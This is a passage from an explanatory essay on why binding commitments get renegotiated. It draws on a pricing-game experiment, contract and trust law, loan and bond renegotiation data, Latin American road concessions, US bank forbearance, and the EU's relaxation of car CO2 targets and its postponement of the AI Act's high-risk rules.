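Cooper and Kühn's students earned a little over $20 each on average for a session of up to two hours, including $6 for turning up. A player could gain 54 units (42 cents) by cheating, and a victim could give up 90 units (69 cents) to punish the cheater. If fear of a stranger's anger kept most players honest, it outweighed about 42 cents. The profit from cheating and the cost of punishing both rise with the stakes, but the sting of a scolding stays about the same, so it would presumably deter less when millions of dollars are involved. However, people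 who have worked together for years may care far more about each other's anger than anonymous students do.

Cooper and Kühn give other reasons for caution about applying their results to firms. Businesses select their managers, so a boardroom may contain a different proportion of people who ignore reproach than a laboratory does. Managers may also see breaking an agreement with a competitor as part of the game, as poker players see a bluff. And they decide in groups, where each may feel more loyalty to colleagues than to someone at another firm.

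The number of parties also matters. Roughly a quarter of the players with a second chat were in the group that cheated on about half of its agreements. A random pair of these players would have a slightly better than even chance of including nobody from that group, but a random ten would have only about a one in twenty chance. If one such player is enough to break an agreement, reproach is a poor safeguard for a treaty among ten countries, even if it works well between two people.

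The statistical evidence is weaker than one would expect from 346 players. Players in a session met one another repeatedly, so one player's behaviour could affect many others, and Cooper and Kühn ran only three sessions of each version. They report that their conclusions hold when they allow for this. They also tried a game with three periods instead of two and found the same behaviour in the first period, so the result probably does not depend on the game being so short.

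No one in the pricing game represented the customers, who in a real market would pay the high prices. The agreement affected only the two players, so they could drop a punishment without harming anyone else. We therefore can't learn from the experiment whether people drop punishments more readily when the harm falls on outsiders, as it fell on the neighbours when the regulator waived the filter rule. The game also had no third player who could refuse a change that the other two wanted.

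## Private contracts: what the law lets parties undo, and how often they do

A court could serve as the third player that the laboratory games lacked. If it enforced the original contract whatever the parties agreed later, neither could rely on a change, because the other might go back on it. But English and American courts generally enforce the new agreement, even when the old one contains a clause forbidding change.

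### Clauses that forbid change

The best-known statement of this rule comes from the New York Court of Appeals, in Beatty v Guggenheim Exploration Company (1919). The company sent Beatty to the Yukon to investigate mining claims that it had an option to buy. His contract barred him from taking an interest in any similar business, and only a signed document could waive or alter its terms. He found other claims that he thought essential to working the first ones, and bought a share in them with a partner. The company's president and general manager knew and agreed, but not in writing. The company later bought those claims too, then argued that Beatty's profit belonged to it because its unwritten consent did not count.

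Judge Benjamin Cardozo disagreed. "Those who make a contract, may unmake it," he wrote, and they may also unmake a clause that forbids change. By consenting orally, the company had waived the requirement that changes be in writing. He also reasoned that the company had only chosen not to claim the profits, which did not change the contract. The court could have decided the case on this ground alone, without the broad principle. The clause also restricted only the form of a change.

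The principle has lasted anyway. The Restatement of Contracts, a summary of American law that judges often follow, contains a similar rule. Davis (2006), in *The Demand for Immutable Contracts*, searched legal databases and found no reported English or American case in which anyone had asked a court to enforce a ban on all changes to a two-party contract.

English law has since become stricter about form, through the UK Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *Rock Advertising Limited v MWB Business Exchange Centres Limited*. MWB ran serviced offices in London and licensed space to Rock for 12 months. A clause in the licence required any variation to be in writing and signed by both sides, as the law firm Stevens & Bolton recounts in *No oral modification clauses are binding*. Six months in, Rock owed £12,000 and proposed to spread the debt over the rest of the licence. Rock said that MWB's credit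 controller had agreed to this orally, the New Law Journal reported. The court held that the clause prevailed over the oral agreement.

Lord Sumption, who gave the lead judgment, reasoned that parties can easily put a variation in writing, and that those who remember the clause and ignore it know the risk. According to UNILEX (2018), a database of international contract law, the court also cited two widely used international codes that enforce such clauses. Both codes make an exception for a party that has reasonably relied on the other's conduct.

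A rule like this prevents careless changes and settles arguments about who agreed to what. It doesn't stop two parties who both want to abandon the original terms. MWB and Rock could have signed the new schedule the same afternoon, and the employer and worker who swap his bonus for a flat wage would need only to put the change in writing and sign it.

Courts refuse to enforce some changes. Davis cites two old cases, one English and one American, in which sailors won a promise of higher pay for work they had already agreed to do, and the courts would not enforce it. Judges can also strike down a change that one party extracted by economic duress. These rules protect a party whom the other has pressured. When both sides want a change, neither complains of duress, and they can always cancel the old contract and sign a new one.

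### Why parties might want a lock

Some scholars think courts should enforce bans on modifying a contract. Jolls (1997), in *Contracts as Bilateral Commitments*, argues that two parties may do better if they can hold themselves to a contract that both will later want to modify. The worker's bonus is one example. Davis, who opposes the idea, gives several others involving a developer who agrees to build a website for a retailer's product launch in October.

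The developer might bid low and raise the price later. Suppose the job costs it 130 and it bids 100, beating an honest rival who could do the work for 110 and bids 120. In August the developer threatens to stop unless the retailer pays 150. The retailer has no time to find anyone else, so it pays. If neither side could change the contract, the developer would have to finish at a loss or walk away with nothing, so it would not make the low bid.

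A commitment not to renegotiate can also encourage careful work that no court could measure, such as a good design. Suppose a developer and a retailer agree that when a site is finished, the developer will name one price and the retailer will accept or refuse it. If the site is worth 200 to the retailer, the developer can ask for slightly less than 200, so it recovers its spending on any improvement that adds more value than it costs. But if the retailer can refuse and then haggle, they might settle on 100, because the site is useless to anyone else. A developer who expects that won't spend 120 on the design. The arrangement works only if a refusal ends the deal, even though both would regret that at the time. The retailer need not lose by agreeing to these terms, because the developer can pay it in advance for doing so.

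In Davis's last example, the parties benefit at someone else's expense. Suppose a software firm sells a service for 100 that costs it 80 to provide, and customers must pay a penalty of 40 if they switch supplier. A rival with costs of 70 would have to charge 60 or less to attract a customer, so it stays out. If the firm and the customer can change the contract, the firm will accept anything above its lost profit of 20 to release the customer. The rival can then charge nearly 80 and enter the market. A ban on changing the contract would keep the rival out, so a court that enforced every such ban would also protect established firms from lower-cost competitors.

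### Changed circumstances and rule by the past

A lock also blocks changes that the parties would have wanted to allow from the start, as it did when the filter turned out to cost 60. Davis points out that exceptions are hard to write in advance. If a developer's pay depends on the number of visitors, both sides might want to excuse the developer after a severe recession, but they would struggle to define "severe recession" in the contract. They may have to choose between a contract they can always change and one they can never change.

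Even parties who would both gain from a lock may hesitate to ask for one. A retailer that asks may reveal that it has few other developers to turn to. If a developer seems eager for one, the retailer may conclude that the developer doesn't mind risk and offer it less.

*Designing Contract Modification* adds that the chance to renegotiate can lead people to form relationships sooner. Someone who expects better offers next year may refuse or delay signing a long contract if its terms can never change. If they can reopen the terms later, they may sign today, and both sides get the benefits of a long relationship.

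There is also a moral objection to enforcing bans on renegotiation. When a court holds someone to a contract against his will, it normally does so for the sake of the other party, who relied on him. If both want to be released, only their earlier selves, who knew less, would object. Supporters of enforcement reply that the earlier selves had a reason for wanting to be bound. Davis quotes the legal scholars Schwartz and Scott, who argue that refusing to enforce a ban contradicts a basic justification for having contract law.

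The reply is convincing when the same two people signed the contract last month and wanted to be locked in for their own benefit, but much less so decades later, when the people living under it may never have agreed to it.

### A lock that nobody seems to use

Davis's main argument against enforcing bans on changing a contract is that parties can already get the same result and apparently choose not to. Schelling's house buyer made a bet with one outsider, whom the seller could pay to release the buyer. Davis replaces the outsider with a trust, a legal arrangement in which trustees hold property for others. The parties promise that if they ever change the contract, whoever gains will give the gain to a trust with many beneficiaries.

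The trustee can sue for this money but has no power to settle or waive the claim. The parties would have to find every beneficiary and buy their consent. If the trustee took a bribe, any single beneficiary could go to court and have the trustee removed.

The trustee also needs to find out about the change, so Davis would give a share of the money to the party that loses by it. In the wage example, the employer and the worker both like the flat 146 when they agree to it, but one of them regrets it once the result is known. If the project succeeds, the worker has given up 23, and if it fails, the employer has overpaid by 82. The loser would report the swap, and the other would have to hand over the gain. Both can foresee this, so they have little reason to agree to the swap. They cannot waive the reward for reporting, because the terms of the trust forbid it.

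Davis knew of nobody who had used this technique, though he had asked a small group of senior New York corporate lawyers and presented the idea to mostly academic audiences. He doubts that ignorance is the reason, because Canadian lawyers use the same elements when they package loans and sell them to investors. He concludes that very few parties would gain much from an unchangeable contract.

This is suggestive, but he admits that his knowledge is limited, and no court has tested the technique. The lack of demand is also not evidence about contracts that protect outsiders, because the outsiders would not be the ones asking for a lock.

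### When someone else holds the key

In professional sport, a player and a team often cannot rewrite their contract even if both want to. The National Hockey League's 2005 agreement between players and teams bars any renegotiation of individual contracts, and the National Basketball Association's 1999 agreement limits how often pay can rise and by how much. Davis thinks the basketball rules exist mainly to stop teams from evading the league's limits on total salaries. Evasion would hurt the other teams, so they have their own reason not to waive the rules.

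#### Trusts and their founders

Under the English rule in Saunders v Vautier (1841), adult beneficiaries who together own the whole interest in a trust can end it if they all agree. The person who set the trust's terms doesn't count as a party to that decision after handing over the property, so the beneficiaries can end the trust against the founder's wishes. In that case, a man had left stock to trustees, who were to reinvest the dividends until Daniel Vautier turned 25. Vautier asked for the stock at 21, and the court let him have it.

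In Claflin v Claflin (1889), a Massachusetts court made a son wait for his inheritance even though nobody else had a claim to the money. His father had left him $10,000 at 21, another $10,000 at 25 and the rest at 30, and the son sued to get the rest early. The court refused because the father was entitled to put conditions on his gift.

English law treats the beneficiaries as the only parties to a trust. In Massachusetts the founder's wishes act as a veto. American law generally lets a living founder and all the beneficiaries end a trust together, but once the founder has died nobody can persuade him to drop his veto, and the trust becomes about as hard to undo as a private arrangement can be. It is also the plainest example of past wishes binding the living, since nobody can ask the father whether he would have relented if his son had fallen ill or wanted to buy a business.

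The founder of an English trust can make it harder to end by including someone not yet born among the beneficiaries, because that person cannot agree to end it. Since 1958 a court has been able to consent on behalf of the unborn, but generally only to a change that benefits them.

#### Bondholders who must each agree

A company that sells bonds to the public may owe money to thousands of investors who never meet. Under section 316(b) of the US Trust Indenture Act of 1939, nobody can impair a bondholder's right to receive principal and interest when due, or to sue for them, without that bondholder's consent. A majority can change many other terms. The Act also allows bond contracts to let the holders of 75% of the debt postpone everyone's interest by up to three years.

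The section protects each investor from the others. Investors can still all agree to accept less, but the section makes that agreement hard to reach. Suppose a company owes 100 investors 100 each. It can pay 6,000 in total if it stays open and 3,000 if it closes. It asks each investor to accept 55. If all agree, each gets 55 instead of the 30 they would get if it closed. But an investor who refuses is still owed 100, and the company can afford to pay up to 11 such investors in full, so each investor would like to be one of them. If more than 11 refuse, the company closes.

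Like the regulator in the filter example, the bondholders would all rather give way than see the company close. But each would rather let the others make the concession, so they may fail to reach a settlement. This makes the threat of closure more believable, which gives the company a reason to borrow carefully. However, a company in trouble through bad luck may also close when it shouldn't.

Davis notes that a US bankruptcy court can change a company's bonds without every holder's consent. Governments have no such court, so when he wrote, a government bond that required unanimous consent could be almost impossible to change. Many governments have since issued bonds that a large majority of holders can change. Davis warns that a unanimity clause in an American corporate bond does not show that the company and its investors wanted to limit their own ability to renegotiate, because the law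 protects payment rights anyway.

### How often borrowers and lenders rewrite loans

Companies also borrow privately from banks, and often renegotiate those loans. Roberts and Sufi (2009), in *Renegotiation of financial contracts*, took a random sample of 1,000 loan agreements that US listed companies signed between 1996 and 2005. The average loan was for $450 million over 3.3 years. Roberts and Sufi read the companies' later filings with the securities regulator and recorded the first change to the amount, interest rate or length of each loan. They excluded changes that the original contract provided for, such as a higher rate after a credit downgrade.

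The parties changed 645 of the loans before they were due, and 208 ran their full term without such a change. The table leaves out the other 147, either because the company stopped filing or because the loan was still running when the study ended.

| Original length of loan | Loans | Share changed early |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 194 | 27% |
| 1 to 3 years | 172 | 73% |
| 3 to 5 years | 255 | 94% |
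| Over 5 years | 232 | 98% |

Among loans of more than a year, 90% were changed. Leaving out the 147 loans probably overstates that share slightly, but it would still be above 70% if none of them had changed. The first change came after an average of 538 days, less than halfway through the loan's term.

The changes were also large. Where Roberts and Sufi had detailed data, the loan's length changed by an average of 766 days, its amount by $193 million and its interest rate by 0.64 percentage points. Of all the changed loans, 57% became longer, 56% became larger and 29% became smaller. Only 11% moved to a new lead bank.

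Changing the rate or length of a loan often requires the consent of every lender, much as section 316(b) requires for bonds. The average loan had between eight and nine lenders, and one had 61. Yet Roberts and Sufi found that the number of lenders had no detectable effect on whether a loan changed. They suggest that lenders who deal with each other repeatedly have less reason to hold out, that lenders may follow the lead bank, and that most changes do not require lenders to take a loss.

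Requiring many signatures is therefore a weak safeguard against renegotiation when the signatories know each other and expect to gain. It is probably much stronger when a company asks scattered bondholders to accept less. Roberts and Sufi did not count changes to public bonds, so their data don't show how large the difference is. The data also don't rule out that lenders bring in fewer partners when they expect to renegotiate.

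### Adjusting to news or forgiving a failure

A renegotiated loan fails as a commitment only if expecting the change would have made the borrower behave worse beforehand, so a high rate of renegotiation does not mean that most loans fail. Roberts and Sufi point out that every change they observed must have suited both sides at the time, since either could have insisted on the original terms. That alone does not show that the loans worked as commitments, because the swap of the bonus for a flat wage also suited both sides.

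For most of these loans, expecting a renegotiation probably would not weaken a company's incentive to do well. Companies were more likely to get more credit or a lower rate when their assets had grown, and a company that expects a larger loan if it does well has no reason to do badly. Changes also followed the wider economy. Companies got better terms when the stock market rose, and changes of every kind became rarer as banks' finances weakened. A company cannot control these things, so expecting its loan to adjust to them gives it no reason to slack. Fewer than 18% of the changes were directly or indirectly linked to a missed payment or a breach of a covenant, which is a condition in the loan such as a limit on debt.

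Those 18% include cases like the filter waiver, in which the lender could call in the loan but both sides prefer to keep it going. The lender can still demand something in return. In 15% of the changed loans, the company got worse terms, such as a higher rate without a larger loan. If those terms leave the company worse off than if it had performed well, it still has a reason to perform well.

Lenders can also use the original contract to strengthen their position in a later renegotiation. Nearly three-quarters of the loans contained a pricing grid, a schedule that raises the interest rate as the company's finances weaken. Loans with a grid were renegotiated about as often as loans without one. But when a company's cash flow fell, a grid tied to cash flow made it more likely that the parties would agree on a smaller loan at a higher rate. Roberts and Sufi's explanation is that the rate rises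 automatically, so a struggling company that would otherwise have been happy with its old terms needs to negotiate, and the lender can ask for something in return.

The study leaves out the waivers that would be most worrying. Roberts and Sufi counted a relaxed covenant only if the amount, rate or length of the loan also changed. If a bank excused a breach and charged nothing for it, the loan would appear in their data as unchanged.

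## Regulators and firms that relax a rule together

When a public authority excuses a firm from an obligation, people outside the deal often lose by it, which is rarely true when a bank excuses a borrower's breach and gets nothing in return. The authority also tends to leave a record, such as an amended contract or a new law, so we can see who agreed to the change and who lost by it.

One explanation for such changes is the shared temptation that undid the filter rule. Firms don't comply because they expect the authority to give way, and it does. Another is that both sides came to see that the rule was bad. The two cases can look identical on the day of the change, since in both most firms are unready, the penalties would be painful, and the authority calls the deadline unrealistic. Even firms that did nothing for years can truthfully say that they cannot comply in time.

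### Telling temptation from correction

Suppose ten firms have five years to install cleaner equipment. In one case, three install it at about the cost the regulator predicted, and the other seven wait and then ask for more time. In another, all ten try, but seven find that the equipment costs them five times the prediction. In both cases, seven firms miss the deadline and the regulator extends it.

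In both versions, the extension hurts the three firms that complied, because they paid for something their rivals can put off. Those three may wait as well when the next rule comes. Since the harm occurs either way, it doesn't show which explanation is right. The cost of complying is better evidence. If ordinary firms met the deadline at roughly the predicted cost, the others probably could have too.

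The timing of investment also helps show whether relaxing a rule was a correction. If firms are responding to bad news about costs, they should cut spending when the news arrives. If they are counting on a reprieve, spending should fall when one starts to look likely, whatever has happened to costs. Relaxing a rule close to its deadline is weaker evidence of such a reprieve, since that is also when people notice the rule's faults. If the timing instead follows something irrelevant to the rule's merits, such as an election, the change is harder to explain as a correction.

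### Roads, water and the next government

Under a concession, a government lets a private company run a public service, such as a toll road or a city's water supply, and charge users for it, typically for 15 to 30 years. In *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (2004), Guasch studied more than 1,000 concessions granted in Latin America and the Caribbean between 1985 and 2000. He counted a contract as renegotiated only if the parties made a significant change that its terms had not provided for, so scheduled tariff reviews did not count.

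The parties renegotiated 30% of the contracts. The share was about 10% in electricity, 55% in transport and 74% in water and sanitation. Renegotiation came an average of 2.2 years after the award, or 1.6 years in water, and 85% of renegotiations came within four years.

Only the government and the company had to agree. Users had no say, and on average they did worse. Tariffs rose in 62% of the renegotiated contracts and fell in 19%. In 69% the company got more time to make its promised investments, and in 62% it was allowed to invest less.

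Guasch expects some changes in any long contract and thinks they can do good. But it would be odd for so many 30-year contracts to become obsolete in two or three years, and the way governments awarded and supervised them suggests another reason for the changes. The first two rows of the table exclude telecommunications.

| Feature of the concession | Share renegotiated |
|---|---|
| Companies competed for it | 46% |
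| Government negotiated with one company | 8% |
| Lowest proposed tariff won | 60% |
| Highest payment to the government won | 11% |
| A regulatory agency existed | 17% |
| No regulatory agency existed | 61% |

A company can win an auction by promising a low tariff and then raise it later. Guasch worries that auctions will therefore pick the company that is best at renegotiating rather than the most efficient one. A company that negotiates alone with the government can get good terms at the start, so it has less need to reopen them.

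The figures for regulatory agencies suggest that a body outside the deal can help, but they don't control for other factors. Agencies may have been more common in sectors where the government could easily find another supplier, and Guasch thinks companies in those sectors had less power to demand changes, with or without an agency.

Companies alone asked for 61% of the renegotiations. A government that gives in because a company threatens to abandon a city's water supply may be more like the victim of a breach than a willing party. The evidence on roads better fits the case where both sides want to drop the commitment.

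#### Extra works on credit

Engel, Fischer and Galetovic (2019), in *Soft budgets and endogenous renegotiations in transport PPPs*, examined 59 road concessions in Chile, Colombia and Peru, using data from 1993 to 2010. (PPPs are public-private partnerships, a broader name for such contracts.)

| | Chile | Colombia | Peru |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road concessions | 20 | 25 | 14 |
| Share renegotiated at least once | 85% | 84% | 71% |
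| Renegotiations per concession | 2.9 | 17.2 | 3.4 |
| Years from award to first renegotiation | 2.7 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Amount renegotiated, as a share of initial investment | 16.5% | 85.1% | 13.7% |
| Share of renegotiations settled by mutual agreement | 83% | 98% | 100% |

Governments led most of the renegotiations in Chile and Peru. Engel and colleagues could trace the money in Chile, where 84% of it went to additional works. After floods in Santiago in 2001, for instance, the government wanted new storm drains but would not pay for them from the budget. It renegotiated three urban highway contracts so that the highway companies would build the drains, and scheduled the payments to begin several years later.

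In another case, a president had promised as a candidate that the city of San Antonio would get a toll-free road to its port. His government got the 8-kilometre road, which it valued at about $45 million, by letting the company that ran the highway from Santiago raise its tolls, so motorists on that highway paid for the new road.

Engel and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of a government that may lose the next election. Suppose it has 100 to spend on roads over two terms, and the public's satisfaction in each term is the square root of the spending. The public does best with 50 in each. But a government that has an even chance of losing office and values the second term only if it is still in power would rather spend 80 now and leave 20. The legislature limits first-term spending to 50.

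The government signs a road contract for 50, then asks the company to build another 30 now in return for a payment of 30 in the next term. The company agrees because its contract will bind whoever wins the election. The next government will then have 20 left to spend. The legislature doesn't vote on the change, and in most countries the new obligation doesn't appear in the accounts as debt.

Some countries have responded by making governments hold an auction for the extra works. This removes the company's profit from the renegotiation but leaves the government just as able to spend its successor's money. Suppose the original works cost 50 to build and the extra works cost 30, and that without an auction the company could charge 40 for the extra works. Competing companies that foresee this will bid 40 for the original works, so the government pays 80 in total with or without the auction.

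#### Bad design or a blank cheque

Engel and colleagues acknowledge that poor planning could also produce early and frequent renegotiations. As a rough benchmark, Engel, Fischer and Galetovic write in *Renegotiation in Public-Private Partnerships* (2014) that the cost of building a road in developed countries usually exceeds the final estimate by at most about 10%. Renegotiations during construction added 5.4% in Chile, 12.5% in Peru and 56% in Colombia. Ordinary mistakes could account for the Chilean figure but hardly for the Colombian one.

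They also find that at least 60% of the renegotiated amounts fell on later governments. This is not damning in itself, because a road lasts for decades and later users benefit from it. The link with elections is stronger evidence. Bitrán, Nieto-Parra and Robledo (2013), in *Opening the Black Box of Contract Renegotiations*, studied 61 road contracts in the same three countries. When governments led a renegotiation in their last year in office, they pushed a larger share of the cost into the future. Additions to the roads also cost more in that year. Design faults would not explain why costs rose just before a government left.

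Companies seem to have anticipated renegotiation. Engel and colleagues cite studies by Athias and Nuñez that found that bidders for road concessions underbid more where weaker institutions make renegotiation easier. If underbidding came only from optimism about traffic, it should not depend on how easily the contract can change.

Corruption can add to the temptation to renegotiate. Campos, Engel and colleagues (2021), in *The Ways of Corruption in Infrastructure*, studied Odebrecht, a Brazilian construction company that paid bribes partly to get better terms in renegotiations. Costs rose by an average of 70.8% on projects where it paid bribes and 5.6% on the others. The company may have bribed officials where it had most to gain, so the bribes may not have caused the whole difference.

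Chile has since tightened its rules with a 2010 law that limits renegotiation, which Fischer (2011) calls one of the law's critical innovations. He describes how concession companies had paid ministry staff for nonexistent work through paper companies and recovered the money by overcharging in renegotiations. IFLR's *The right of the Chilean State to early terminate public work concessions* explains that the law also created a technical panel to help resolve disputes. The panel may help when a company presses a reluctant ministry, but it has less to do when the two agree.

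Engel and colleagues instead propose counting the obligations in these contracts, including any the parties add later, as public spending, subject to the same oversight as the rest of the budget. A government could then not add works without going through the legislature. The UK had a similar rule in the 1980s and abandoned it about a decade later.

### Banks that regulators would rather not close

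Around 1980, American savings and loan associations, which took deposits and made home loans, were paying more for deposits than they earned on their old fixed-rate mortgages. Many soon owed depositors more than their assets were worth. The federal fund that insured the deposits did not have enough money to close all the insolvent associations. The regulator cut the required capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, from 5% to 4% in 1980 and to 3% in 1982. It also let many insolvent associations stay open, a practice called forbearance.

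Suppose an association has loans worth 95 and owes depositors 100. Closing it costs the insurer 5. If it stays open, the owners can put the money into risky property loans that will be worth either 110 or 70, with even odds. The owners gain 10 if the gamble succeeds and lose nothing if it fails, so staying open is worth 5 to them on average. The insurer pays nothing if the gamble succeeds and 30 if it fails, or 15 on average. The regulator avoids a failure today and has an even chance of avoiding one altogether.

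The owners and the regulator both prefer to wait, although waiting triples the insurer's expected loss. Other institutions' premiums funded the insurer, and when that money ran out, taxpayers funded it. The clean-up cost them more than $120 billion.

Forbearance can be sound policy when a capital shortage is temporary or when closing many institutions at once would push down the value of their assets, but these reasons are hard to extend to forbearance in general. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 72 banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991), supervision failed in about half of the cases to raise the bank's capital or correct the causes of its problems. Regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with banks. GAO judged that they could and should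 have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72 cases.

The banks were also more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest powers. Regulators may have used those powers where they expected results, so this doesn't show how much the same treatment would have helped the other banks.

#### A rule with a trigger

In 1991 GAO proposed a "tripwire" system, in which specific unsafe practices would oblige regulators to act. Later that year Congress passed a law requiring *prompt corrective action*, which relies mainly on capital. As a bank's capital falls below set levels, its regulator must impose tighter restrictions, such as stopping dividends and limiting growth. Once tangible equity, roughly the owners' stake without items such as goodwill, falls to 2% of assets, the regulator has 90 days to put the bank into receivership or take other action.

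The regulator can take another course only with the agreement of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which pays the depositors of failed banks and so would bear the cost. But the FDIC is also the main federal supervisor of many smaller banks. Congress also asked regulators to set safety standards that did not depend on capital. GAO's *Deposit Insurance* (2007) traces both measures to weak oversight during the crisis of the 1980s.

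The financial crisis of 2007 was the first severe test of the rule. By mid-2011 more than 300 insured institutions had failed, costing the insurance fund almost $60 billion, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). The Federal Reserve OIG (2011), the inspector general's office at the US central bank, found that regulators had applied the rule appropriately. It blamed the losses on the inherent limits of a capital-based rule and on the speed and severity of the downturn.

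According to American Banker's *GAO Becomes Bank Ally in Claiming Regulators Too Focused on Capital Levels*, GAO similarly concluded that a bank's capital falls only after other signs of trouble have appeared, so regulators who waited for it to fall did little to save banks or contain the government's costs. GAO recommended modifying the rule. The size of the losses doesn't show that the rule was useless, because they might have been larger without it.

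The trigger is also weak because regulators and banks can agree on how to measure capital. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 4, and should write off loans worth 3. The full write-off would cut its capital to about 1% of assets and start the 90-day clock. If its examiner accepts a write-off of 1 for now, its capital stays at about 3% and the clock doesn't start, though nobody has openly waived the rule.

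IndyMac, a large California savings bank, and its regulator did something close to this in 2008. The Treasury's inspector general found that the regulator had let the bank count $18 million in its March accounts, though its parent company didn't pay the money in until May. This kept the bank in the top capital category. IndyMac failed that July.

### Carmakers and the three-year average

EU law gives each carmaker a target for the average carbon dioxide emissions of the new cars it sells, and charges €95 per car for every gram per kilometre above it. Carmakers had known the tighter 2025 targets since 2019, but by early 2025 several expected to miss them. Volkswagen warned analysts that it might owe more than $1.5 billion in penalties for that year, according to ESG Today's *EU Lawmakers Adopt Rules Giving Automakers More Time to Meet Emissions Targets*. The president of the European Commission,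 Ursula von der Leyen, cited "a clear demand for more flexibility on CO2 targets" from industry leaders.

On 1 April 2025, after a "Strategic Dialogue" on the car industry's future (Europalov), the European Commission proposed judging each carmaker on its average CO2 emissions over 2025, 2026 and 2027 together instead of year by year (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *CO2 emissions in cars*). The proposal became law in June (European Parliament, *Additional flexibility as regards the calculation of manufacturers' compliance*, 2025).

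The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, both had to agree to the softened CO2 targets, and they did so quickly. newmobility.news' *EU Parliament gives the nod on softened EU CO2 targets* (2025) reports that the Council had already approved the exact text when Parliament passed it. National parliaments normally get eight weeks to examine a proposal, but the legislators skipped that period on grounds of urgency, according to the text published by the Council of the EU.

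Carmakers had no vote, but their unreadiness had created the urgency. People affected by the extra emissions could rely only on their elected representatives, while the neighbours of the filter plant did not have even that protection.

#### An interest-free loan

Suppose a carmaker sells a million cars a year against a target of 94 grams. Its average is 100 in 2025, 94 in 2026 and 88 in 2027. Under the yearly rule it would owe €570 million for 2025, and beating the target in 2027 would not get the money back. Under the three-year rule it owes nothing, because its average over the three years is 94.

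Under averaging, the carmaker must still make up what it missed, as under the climate rule of Heitzig and colleagues, but the EU adds nothing to the shortfall for the delay. If electric cars were going to get cheaper by 2027 anyway, the carmaker gains by waiting.

A carmaker may also wait too long. If it stays at 100 grams in 2026 as well, it would have to reach 82 in 2027 to meet its three-year target. If it reaches only 94, its three-year average is 98 and it owes €1.14 billion, the same as under the yearly rule but all at once. The EU would then face the decision it avoided in 2025, with a bigger penalty.

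#### Whether the carmakers could have complied

The case for a correction is that demand for electric cars grew more slowly than expected. Carmakers can't build a continent's charging network or make people buy electric cars, but they do set their prices and decide when to launch cheaper models. A target that tightens only every five years gives them little reason to sell more electric cars in between, so slow sales in 2024 may partly reflect their own timing.

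Carmakers that were ready to meet the target offer better evidence. EU law lets carmakers combine their fleets, so one that beats its target can sell its surplus to one that misses. A carmaker 6 grams over the target would pay up to €570 per car to avoid the penalty. Once it has two more years to catch up, it will pay less, and the carmaker that complied early loses part of its reward. A sharp fall in the price of this surplus after the Commission announced its plan would show how much early compliers lost. To judge whether the original target was sensible, one would also need to know how many ordinary carmakers, as opposed to those that make only electric cars, were on course to meet it and at what cost.

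The Commission went further in December 2025. EU law required all new cars to have zero tailpipe emissions from 2035. The Commission proposed a 90% cut instead, with carmakers offsetting the remaining 10% through low-carbon European steel and through synthetic and plant-based fuels. Like the 2025 change, this needed the agreement of Parliament and the Council to become law.

The proposal looks more like a correction than the 2025 change does, because it came nine years before the deadline, when no carmaker faced an imminent penalty and all of them had time to adjust. The 2025 change came after the target year had begun. But a carmaker deciding in 2026 whether to build another battery plant has seen the EU relax one target and propose to relax another within a year, and it might reasonably expect further relaxation.

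If carmakers cancel electric projects, that alone won't prove they are counting on further concessions, because weak demand and Chinese competition would also discourage investment. Cancellations that followed the Commission's announcements, with no matching change in sales, would be stronger evidence.

### The AI Act, postponed six days before its deadline

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates suppliers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers. Among other things, suppliers must manage risks, keep technical records, arrange human oversight and show that their systems comply. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

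On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Negotiators for Parliament and the Council failed to agree in April 2026 but reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament adopted the change in June, and the Council gave final approval on 29 June (CMS 2026). The new law took effect on 27 July. It delayed the rules by 16 months for stand-alone systems, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for AI inside products, to 2 August 2028.

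Again, only the legislators could vote, and much of the harm falls on people whose job or loan applications go through these systems. The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers significantly change the design. The delay therefore gives companies 16 more months to sell systems that may never have to comply.

#### The missing standards

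The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards meant to spell out the duties were late and many member states had not yet set up the authorities to enforce them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the change as addressing "acknowledged implementation challenges".

This is a better reason than carmakers had. A carmaker knew how many grams of CO2 it had to cut, whereas a company selling recruitment software could not be sure what would count as adequate human oversight. The Act doesn't require companies to follow the standards, so they could have complied in their own way, but they would have risked paying for the wrong system. The August deadline also put little pressure on companies, because there were no authorities to enforce the duties.

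The companies also could not have caused the delay simply by refusing to invest, though they do take part in the committees that write the standards. Most of the responsibility lies with the EU and its members, which set a deadline that depended on their own work and then fell behind on it. That is a poor way to run a commitment, but it differs from the filter case, where the regulator had done its part and the firm had not.

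Critics see the missing standards as a pretext. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* calls the deal the first significant rollback of EU digital regulation. It also says legislators spared machinery from having to meet both the AI Act and the EU's separate machinery rules, after lobbying by the German chancellor. A wiki is a weak source for who influenced whom, but the exemption is relevant because late standards can justify only a delay until they arrive. A permanent exemption needs a separate argument, such as that the machinery rules already protect people well enough.

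Other parts of the law fit the critics' account less well. The law adds prohibitions that take effect on 2 December 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*; the Slovenian regulator AKOS, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*). It also sets fixed dates, as Leaseurope (2026) stresses. The Commission had first proposed that the start depend on its own decision that standards and other support were ready, with the same dates as the latest possible start. Fixed dates leave less room for quiet adjustments, though legislators can move them again.

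#### Companies that had prepared

Between November 2025 and July 2026, companies had to decide whether to prepare for an August deadline that might be postponed. Suppose a supplier needed six months to comply. It would have had to start by February, before anyone knew whether the postponement would pass. If it started and the postponement then passed, it would have spent the money 16 months earlier than necessary, while rivals that waited could spend theirs on their products. If it waited and the negotiations failed, it would have broken the law in August, but few authorities were ready to act, so it could expect to go unpunished for a while.

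Holding back was therefore the safer choice, even for a company that thought the duties sensible. A supplier that did start would probably get some use from its work, since the duties still apply from December 2027, but only if the final standards are close to what it guessed.

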